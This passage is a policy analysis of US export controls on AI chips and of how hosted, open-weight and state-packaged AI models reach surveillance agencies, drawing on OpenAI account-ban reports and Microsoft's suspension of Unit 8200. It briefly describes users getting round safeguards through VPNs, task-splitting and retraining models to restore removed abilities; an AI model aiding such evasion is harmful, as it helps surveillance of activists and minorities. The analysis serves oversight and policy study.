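The sanctions on camera makers seem to have done the most damage when they blocked access to chip factories. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon lost most of its market for surveillance camera chips after US rules cut it off from foreign manufacturers. This is the best evidence from the surveillance trade that chip manufacturing is a strong point of control.

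### Why the control is indirect

The same H200 chip can train a language model, recommend videos or search for faces, so no one can tell from the chip alone what its owner runs on it. Recognition software also needs far less computing power than the most advanced AI.

The imaginary city described earlier captured 300,000 faces a day. Suppose the software needs 25 billion calculations to turn one face into a vector, or 7.5 × 10¹⁵ for a day's faces. An H200 can in theory do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second, so by this rough estimate one chip could process the day's faces in about four seconds.

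Finding the faces in the video takes more computation. If 1,000 cameras each send ten pictures a second, and each picture needs 20 billion calculations, the total is 2 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, or a tenth of one chip's theoretical speed. Real software runs well below that speed, and searching video by written description needs larger models. Even so, the city could probably manage with a few dozen chips at most, and older or Chinese ones would do.

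Limits on AI chips are therefore a poor way to keep facial recognition from a police force, and the American rules don't have that aim. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, gives weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as examples of the threats it is meant to reduce, but not repression by police.

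### From country tiers to case-by-case licences

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips (Mince, 2025, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*). The rule sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy fairly freely, most other countries faced limits on quantity, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced the strictest controls.

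Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau promised a replacement but took 18 months to formally rescind the old rule, and in the meantime exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

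Washington did relax one restriction during that period. After a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, in 2025, President Donald Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January 2026. Until then, officials had started from a presumption that they would refuse such sales. They now review each application for chips up to roughly the H200's level on its merits, if the exporter meets several conditions:

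- An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment in the United States.
- Shipments to China of any one product can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers.
- Exports mustn't delay American orders.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, to stop unauthorised companies from using the chips over the internet.
- The application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

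Since the chips come from Taiwan, they have to go to China through the United States, which collects a 25 percent tariff when they arrive.

### Data centres outside China

The January conditions left a large gap because a Chinese company could rent advanced chips in another country without importing any. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips that an exporter knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

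The rule measures computing power by total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = trillions of calculations per second × bits in each number**

An H200 can do about 1,980 trillion calculations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold for a significant amount is 12 million, or about 760 H200s. A B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count together towards it.

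The bureau also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. The table shows how the rules apply to some typical cases in December 2026.

| Who gets the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Alibaba, for H200s in China | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| Alibaba, for Blackwell chips in China | Yes, with a presumption of refusal |
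| Alibaba, for its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes, with a presumption of refusal |
| A Malaysian company, for local customers | Yes, since November 2026 |
| An American company in Malaysia, with no large Chinese customers | No, if the exporter reports the shipment |
| A German company that rents 1,000 H200s to Alibaba | Yes, with case-by-case review |
| A German company that rents 500 H200s to Alibaba | No, because this is below the threshold |

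Alibaba may thus have a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for its own building in Kuala Lumpur. The rule also exempts computing for "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is running, which it can't learn from the chips alone.

Chip exports to Gulf countries need licences too. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Blackwell chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. These requirements gave the US some influence over how the two companies run their data centres, whereas no exporting government has had such influence over Kampala's command centre.

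The November rule also applies after chips are delivered. A data centre that later starts selling significant computing power to Chinese companies needs a licence to do so, even if it wasn't a party to the original export. Those already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get one. A similar rule for cameras would have required new permission when Myanmar's army took over the Naypyidaw system. The army would presumably have ignored it, but a data centre that needs more American chips has a stronger reason to comply.

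Another change closes the gap that probably let Hikvision's suppliers keep selling it products with little controlled American content. Morrison Foerster explains that sellers can't use the exception for such products when they know controlled chips will go to a data centre covered by the new rule, even as part of a foreign product.

These details could still change, because the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals "contestable".

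### Checking where a chip is

Congress may soon add more restrictions. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott supported a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Legislators plan to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). None of the three was law by 5 December.

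Another of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether they have been diverted. This could be a location signal, an inspection or a statement from the company. A location check can work by timing a chip's reply to a trusted server. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the reply sets a maximum distance:

**maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

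If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the chip is less than 600 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slower response proves little, because network delays could explain it. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip remotely.

Accounts differ on whether the industry can do this at scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

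The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals, and that a company warned of an inspection could move chips before the inspectors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is a good one. Random inspections would largely solve the problem.

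### What happened to the H200s

The H200 licences are the best recent test of how the controls work in practice. In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released normally confidential licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and officials had approved more than 879,000, or about 26 percent, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the US government lists as Chinese military companies.

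EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips* (2026) notes that the records were marked "Approved, not shipped", and few chips arrived at first. In July a senior US official told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). By then the main obstacle was probably Beijing, which had its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their American-licensed chips outside the mainland.

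Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It then stopped shipping them, without saying why or for how long. Reuters reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some sales in a different quarter, or the Hong Kong figure may be too high. If it is right, the US control has no further effect, because American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, and only Beijing is keeping those chips off the mainland.

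### How the comparison with cameras holds up

Allies agree more about chips than they did about cameras, at least at the start of the supply chain. Britain, Australia and Canada restricted Hikvision on their own territory, which did not affect buyers in Africa. The Netherlands and Japan have restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China, which reduces what Chinese factories can make for buyers anywhere. Allies were less willing to accept American limits on how many chips they could buy, as their protests against the 2025 rule showed.

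Advanced AI chips are also harder to replace than surveillance chips. They need the finest circuits, which surveillance chips don't, and fast memory that Chinese companies struggle to produce.

Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Press reports that autumn said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025. Huawei may miss that target, and each of these chips is slower than an H200. But if the plan is roughly right, Washington approved more chips in six months than Huawei makes of its best chip in a year.

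James nevertheless reports that Chinese chips have taken over the home market. This is compatible with a shortage, because Chinese firms can supply most of the chips that buyers in China get while those buyers still want far more than they can find.

Resale through third countries is a bigger problem for chips than it was for cameras, because Hikvision and Huawei could ship their own products to police forces without smugglers. Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand did in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The US government approved about six times as many for export between December 2025 and May 2026, so a change in licensing policy can matter more than smuggling.

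The bureau has few people abroad to catch diverted chips. In 2025 it reportedly had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and four of the five countries it singled out in November 2026 are in that region. Legislators are also asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The House committee says Nvidia's licence applications relied on companies that may be fronts for smuggling.

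Political pressure can also weaken the checks. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules, and this announcement suggests that the White House wanted a stricter rule than the bureau was offering.

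### Do controls buy time or speed up rivals?

Supporters of the controls want to preserve the American lead by limiting the computing power of Chinese AI developers. They can point to the applications for 3.4 million chips. Chinese companies would be unlikely to ask for so many if local products met their needs, although some may have asked for more than they expected to get.

Opponents argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and the money to catch up. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, said in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had an obvious commercial interest, but the argument is serious, because a developer who builds everything on Nvidia's chips and software finds it hard to switch to another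 supplier.

Beijing's import limits weaken Huang's argument. When Washington offered the H200, China's government turned most of the chips away, even though its companies wanted them. Selling more chips can't keep China dependent if its government refuses to let them in. Opponents of export controls can reply that Beijing might never have limited imports this much without the restrictions that began in 2022.

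The history of surveillance technology supports part of each position. Losing access to foreign factories set HiSilicon back by about three years, which is evidence that controls can cause delays. But the sanctions also made it more urgent for Chinese companies to replace foreign parts, which weakened later threats to withhold them. AI chips are harder to make than camera chips, so the delay should be longer, but we can't estimate how much longer from the camera industry.

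Leverage also works only if a government is willing to use it. Washington backed down over ZTE in 2018, and in 2025 it suspended the affiliates rule as part of a deal with China. The H200 permission also followed a summit. Such deals may be worthwhile, but each one makes the controls a less dependable way to limit what China can build.

We can learn very little from camera exports about whether the chip controls push other countries towards Chinese chips. African governments could also buy Western systems but mostly chose Huawei for its package and loans, while the sanctions on CEIEC pushed Ecuador towards Western suppliers. A Malaysian data centre that can't get an American licence for its chips would struggle to switch to Huawei's today, since Kessler expected nearly all of Huawei's 2025 chips to stay in China. That could change if Huawei starts making more chips than Chinese companies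 need and a state bank offers to finance the data centre.

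## Controlling AI models: hosted access, downloadable weights and national packages

A government can use a capable AI model without owning thousands of AI chips. It can pay for internet access to a hosted model, which runs on the provider's or a cloud company's computers. It can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. Or it can buy a national package, in which foreign companies supply models, data centres, software and training, often with help from their own government. The table shows who can control each option and, for comparison, an installed safe city system.

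| How it reaches the government | Who can refuse it? | Who can observe its use? | Who can limit it? | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider or the cloud company | The provider, unless it has promised not to look | The provider, for one customer or one function | The provider, at any time |
| Open-weight model | The developer, but only before release | Only the user | The user's own courts and laws | Nobody |
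| National package | Suppliers, lenders and the exporting government | Whoever runs the data centre | Suppliers, through the parts they still host or update | Suppliers can stop hosted services, but the hardware stays |
| Installed safe city system | The vendor, the lender and sometimes the exporting government | The vendor's technicians, if they work on site | Local courts, or the vendor through licences and updates | Local courts can order it off, while the vendor can usually only stop support |

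A national package may include hosted models, open-weight models or both, and police can connect any of these models to cameras they already have.

### Hosted models: checks, logs and bans

A provider of hosted models has several controls that a camera vendor usually lacks. It can block whole countries, train the model to refuse certain requests, keep a log of what customers ask, and close the accounts of people who break its terms. Several OpenAI reports on accounts it banned show how these controls affect people who want surveillance tools.

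OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a group of users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT write sales pitches for a tool that searched social media for calls to protest. They claimed the tool had already supplied Chinese security services with reports on protests in the West. One user also used ChatGPT to debug what seemed to be the tool's code, which relied mostly on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. OpenAI banned the accounts, which took away the users' programming help but wouldn't have stopped the tool if someone was already running it.

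OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes two more users. One asked ChatGPT for plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. The other, probably connected to a government body, asked for a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people linked to the Uyghurs were travelling. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring itself, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that any government body had used such tools.

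OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who wrote like people who worked with China's public security system. They asked for a system that would collect posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send warnings. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing data but did not explain how to collect it.

OpenAI's own investigators found these users, largely from what they typed and when they typed it. It is harder to tell how quickly, because OpenAI often says only that it "recently" banned an account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fourth case, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement kept access for at least about two weeks. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT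 refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign.

The account therefore still worked about two weeks after the refusal, and the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The campaign had little effect, and its YouTube videos got fewer than ten views each. An immediate ban would have stopped the user from using ChatGPT as an editor, but OpenAI would also have learned much less. According to the user's reports, 300 people did such work in a single province, and teams there had tried Chinese open-weight models on their own computers.

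These are only the cases that OpenAI caught and chose to publish, and it has an interest in presenting American AI as a defence against China. Its country block didn't keep the users out, because they could reach ChatGPT through VPNs. Refusals also work poorly when a user splits a project into tasks that look harmless. Debugging a few lines of code is an ordinary request, and OpenAI can recognise its purpose only if it sees enough of the rest of the project.

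### Microsoft and the Israeli military

A provider may see much less of what a large government customer is doing. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The system collected millions of calls a day in Gaza and the West Bank. The storage began in 2022, according to Lawfare, an American legal publication.

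Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military that spring. In May it said it had found no evidence so far that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported. Whether the military was using Azure for mass surveillance was a separate question, so the review could have been accurate and still missed the surveillance.

After the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages, but not the military's files, because Microsoft promises customers that it won't look at their content in this kind of inquiry. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff on 25 September from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says that these records contained evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including that the military had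 used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking its promise to customers.

The suspension came 50 days after the article and about three years after the storage reportedly began. *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) calls it the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza started. But it reports that Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and that it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the military nor Amazon commented. Microsoft's decision made the unit's work less convenient and took away some AI services, but the unit probably didn't lose any recordings.

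Microsoft could have asked questions earlier without listening to any calls. The unit had stored up to 8,000 terabytes, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. That is enough for about 280 million hours of audio at ordinary telephone quality (64,000 bits a second). A provider has to measure storage to charge for it, so it could require an explanation whenever an intelligence agency stores an unusually large amount.

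The Israeli defence ministry still buys Microsoft services, including cloud computing and AI translation. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) covered in June, lists five changes. Microsoft is revising the checks it makes before signing national security contracts, and will periodically review how its policies apply when a project or the political situation changes. Employees get clearer guidance and a way to report misuse anonymously.

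The fifth change is to how Microsoft manages employees' security clearances in some foreign countries. This could matter because an employee with a clearance may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden to tell head office.

The summary gives Covington's conclusions but very little of its evidence. A month earlier, the American digital rights group EFF had joined Amnesty International, Access Now and others in asking Microsoft to publish the findings. Without the full findings, outsiders can't judge whether the new checks would have caught Unit 8200 in 2022.

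### Models that nobody can recall

Governments that don't want a foreign company to be able to switch off their AI have a strong reason to choose open-weight models. The developer can decide not to release a model, but once people have copied the files, it can't get them back. A licence can forbid surveillance, but the developer can't see whether a police force is obeying it.

At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best closed models by some months. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. If a hosted provider refuses a police force, the force loses access to the newest abilities for a while, but can usually get most of them later from open-weight models. Many surveillance tasks don't need the newest model. The protest-monitoring code uses a version of Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion parameters, which can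 run on a good desktop computer.

Open-weight models let police search their own video by written description without sending it to an outside company. Governments can also use these models to read intercepted messages, which could make a much bigger difference because, until recently, people had to do most of that work.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an interception system captures 30 text messages a day from each of four million people, the number that Pakistan's system can monitor. If each message contains 25 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, the total is 3 billion tokens a day. A model does roughly two calculations per parameter for each token:

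**calculations = 2 × parameters × tokens = 2 × 8 billion × 3 billion ≈ 5 × 10¹⁹**

An H200 chip could in theory process the 120 million messages in about seven hours. Real systems run several times slower, so the government might need a handful of chips. To have people read the same messages at ten seconds each, it would need about 42,000 readers working eight-hour days.

The model would still make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000, it would produce 120,000 false alarms a day, and officers would have to check them or act on bad information. As with face searches, false alarms nearly disappear when police already know whom they want to watch, because a model can summarise one activist's past year of messages without flagging anyone else's. But the model can read only what the interception system captures in readable form, so strong encryption still protects people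 unless someone hacks their phones.

There is also a good case for releasing models openly. Ecuador's emergency services lost maintenance support when US sanctions stopped the country from paying CEIEC. A hospital or ambulance service that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can't lose the model because of a foreign dispute. Journalists and rights groups can use such a model to analyse leaked documents without sending them to a company that might have to hand them over.

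Open release also makes independent testing easier. Auditors could run an open-weight model themselves and look for bias without the vendor's cooperation, which auditors in Buenos Aires depended on. They would still need the police's logs to find out how officers had used the model.

The risk of a new release depends on what people can already download. Another model that translates and summarises text adds little to a police force's abilities, but the first open model to do something new could add a great deal. Developers therefore need to test most carefully for surveillance uses before releasing a model with a new ability. Removing a dangerous ability helps somewhat, but skilled users may be able to restore it by training the model further.

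### National AI packages

The American AI Exports Program offers foreign buyers a package much like a safe city deal. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) invited companies to form consortia and propose "full-stack" packages from April 2026. By July the program had received 78 proposals. The packages include hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications for particular sectors, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

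Chosen consortia get faster export licence reviews and priority access to federal credit (law firm Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*). American officials will also present the packages to potential buyers (International Trade Administration, *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*). Faster reviews became more valuable in November, when the Commerce Department added five countries to those that need licences for AI chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

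That same month the department chose its first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). The programme is now called American SI Exports, with SI standing for "super intelligence" (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Applications for specific export deals were due to open only on 30 November, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press, so it is too early to judge the programme by its sales.

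It isn't clear whether a buying government must meet any human rights conditions. According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*, the bodies that the commerce secretary consults about proposals include the State Department, which wrote the 2020 guidance on surveillance sales. Officials can also consider human rights when reviewing an export licence, though a faster review gives them less time to investigate the buyer. Some suppliers have their own rules. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but wouldn't necessarily cover a police application that another member of its consortium supplied.

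Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy, instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway. This matters for human rights too, because if the government gives credit and faster licences to a deal that was already going ahead, it loses its best chance to ask the buyer for something in return.

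The closest Chinese equivalent to a national AI package among the safe city deals is Huawei's package of cameras and a cloud data centre for Konza in Kenya. A similar offer today could add free Chinese open-weight models. Chinese companies have trouble supplying enough advanced chips, but a government that mainly wants to search video and read messages can use older ones. China's export law doesn't make human rights in the buying country a ground for refusal, and the known conditions on its safe city loans concerned suppliers and repayment. It is unclear how many governments have bought Chinese packages built around language models.

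An AI package could give suppliers more lasting control than a safe city system does. A supplier can suspend models that run on its own computers, and a data centre needs new chips every few years. But if the buyer owns the data centre and runs open-weight models there, suppliers have little more influence than Huawei has over cameras it has already installed.

### Five proposals and their record

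Microsoft's suspension of Unit 8200 is the strongest case for writing end-use terms and a power to suspend into every contract. Microsoft's terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians, so the company could act without waiting for a court or a government. However, the campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT had refused to help, which is a reason not to rely on such terms.

Unit 8200 also had seven weeks to move its recordings before Microsoft acted. A stronger contract would let the provider freeze data and preserve logs as soon as it receives a credible complaint. But freezing an intelligence agency's files over a newspaper article would be drastic, and few governments would sign a contract that allowed it. Suspension is more promising for services that take months to replace than for stored data.

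Conditions on public finance can be very powerful, as Islamabad's tied loan showed. A lender could use them to require secure search logs or independent audits. The main counterexample is Ecuador, which turned to China when Western lenders had shut it out. A government that dislikes one lender's conditions may also be able to borrow elsewhere.

How much a lender can demand depends on the buyer's next best offer. Suppose an American loan for a $500 million package is worth $137 million to the buyer compared with ordinary borrowing, about what Islamabad's loan terms would give. If a Chinese bank offers a loan worth $120 million for an equally good package without conditions, the buyer loses only $17 million by rejecting the American one. Human rights conditions will therefore work best where the American package is clearly better. Lenders also need to keep checking how their money is used after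 they pay it out, because public money can end up supporting surveillance, as it may have done through Frontiir in Myanmar.

Agreed rules among suppliers could stop customers from simply moving to a competitor. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was linked to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published details. If providers shared such information privately and sooner, banned users would find it harder to start again elsewhere, but providers would need strict limits on what they told each other about ordinary customers.

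Bulgaria endorsed the voluntary code on surveillance exports despite its own record, which shows how little an agreement can mean without penalties. An agreement among hosted providers would also do nothing about tasks that open-weight models can already perform. Unless Chinese developers joined, it could mostly protect the few months' lead that closed models have.

The best argument for publishing contracts comes from Belgrade, where even the details on Huawei's website helped campaigners. But the deal in Islamabad went ahead although its price had become public.

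For AI models, a government would need to publish more than the supplier's standard terms. Microsoft's terms were public, but outsiders couldn't see which services Unit 8200 had bought. A useful disclosure would include the agency using the model, the functions it had paid for, and who could suspend them. Intelligence agencies would ask for exemptions, which would hide many of the riskiest contracts.

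The best evidence for supporting oversight in buying countries comes from Buenos Aires, where a court obtained the records that exposed misuse. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) gives a reason to fund such work in democracies too. It compares six AI systems, including American number plate readers, British facial recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. Systems run centrally by security or military bodies often escaped formal oversight, while those split among many organisations left nobody clearly responsible. National packages could easily have the second problem, with the cloud company, the model developer and the local installer each blaming the others. The comparison shows that elections don't prevent these failures, though six hand-picked systems can't show how common they are.

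Myanmar is the obvious case against. Donors can train auditors and pay for lawsuits, but they can't make a junta obey a court.

Hosted models could make oversight easier in countries with working courts. A hosted provider could automatically send a copy of each search log to an independent body, which would prevent a repeat of what happened in Buenos Aires, where the only copy was erased. After a coup, however, these logs would give the new rulers a list of everyone the old police had looked for. The contract should therefore specify when the provider must stop sending logs and who may order the copies destroyed.
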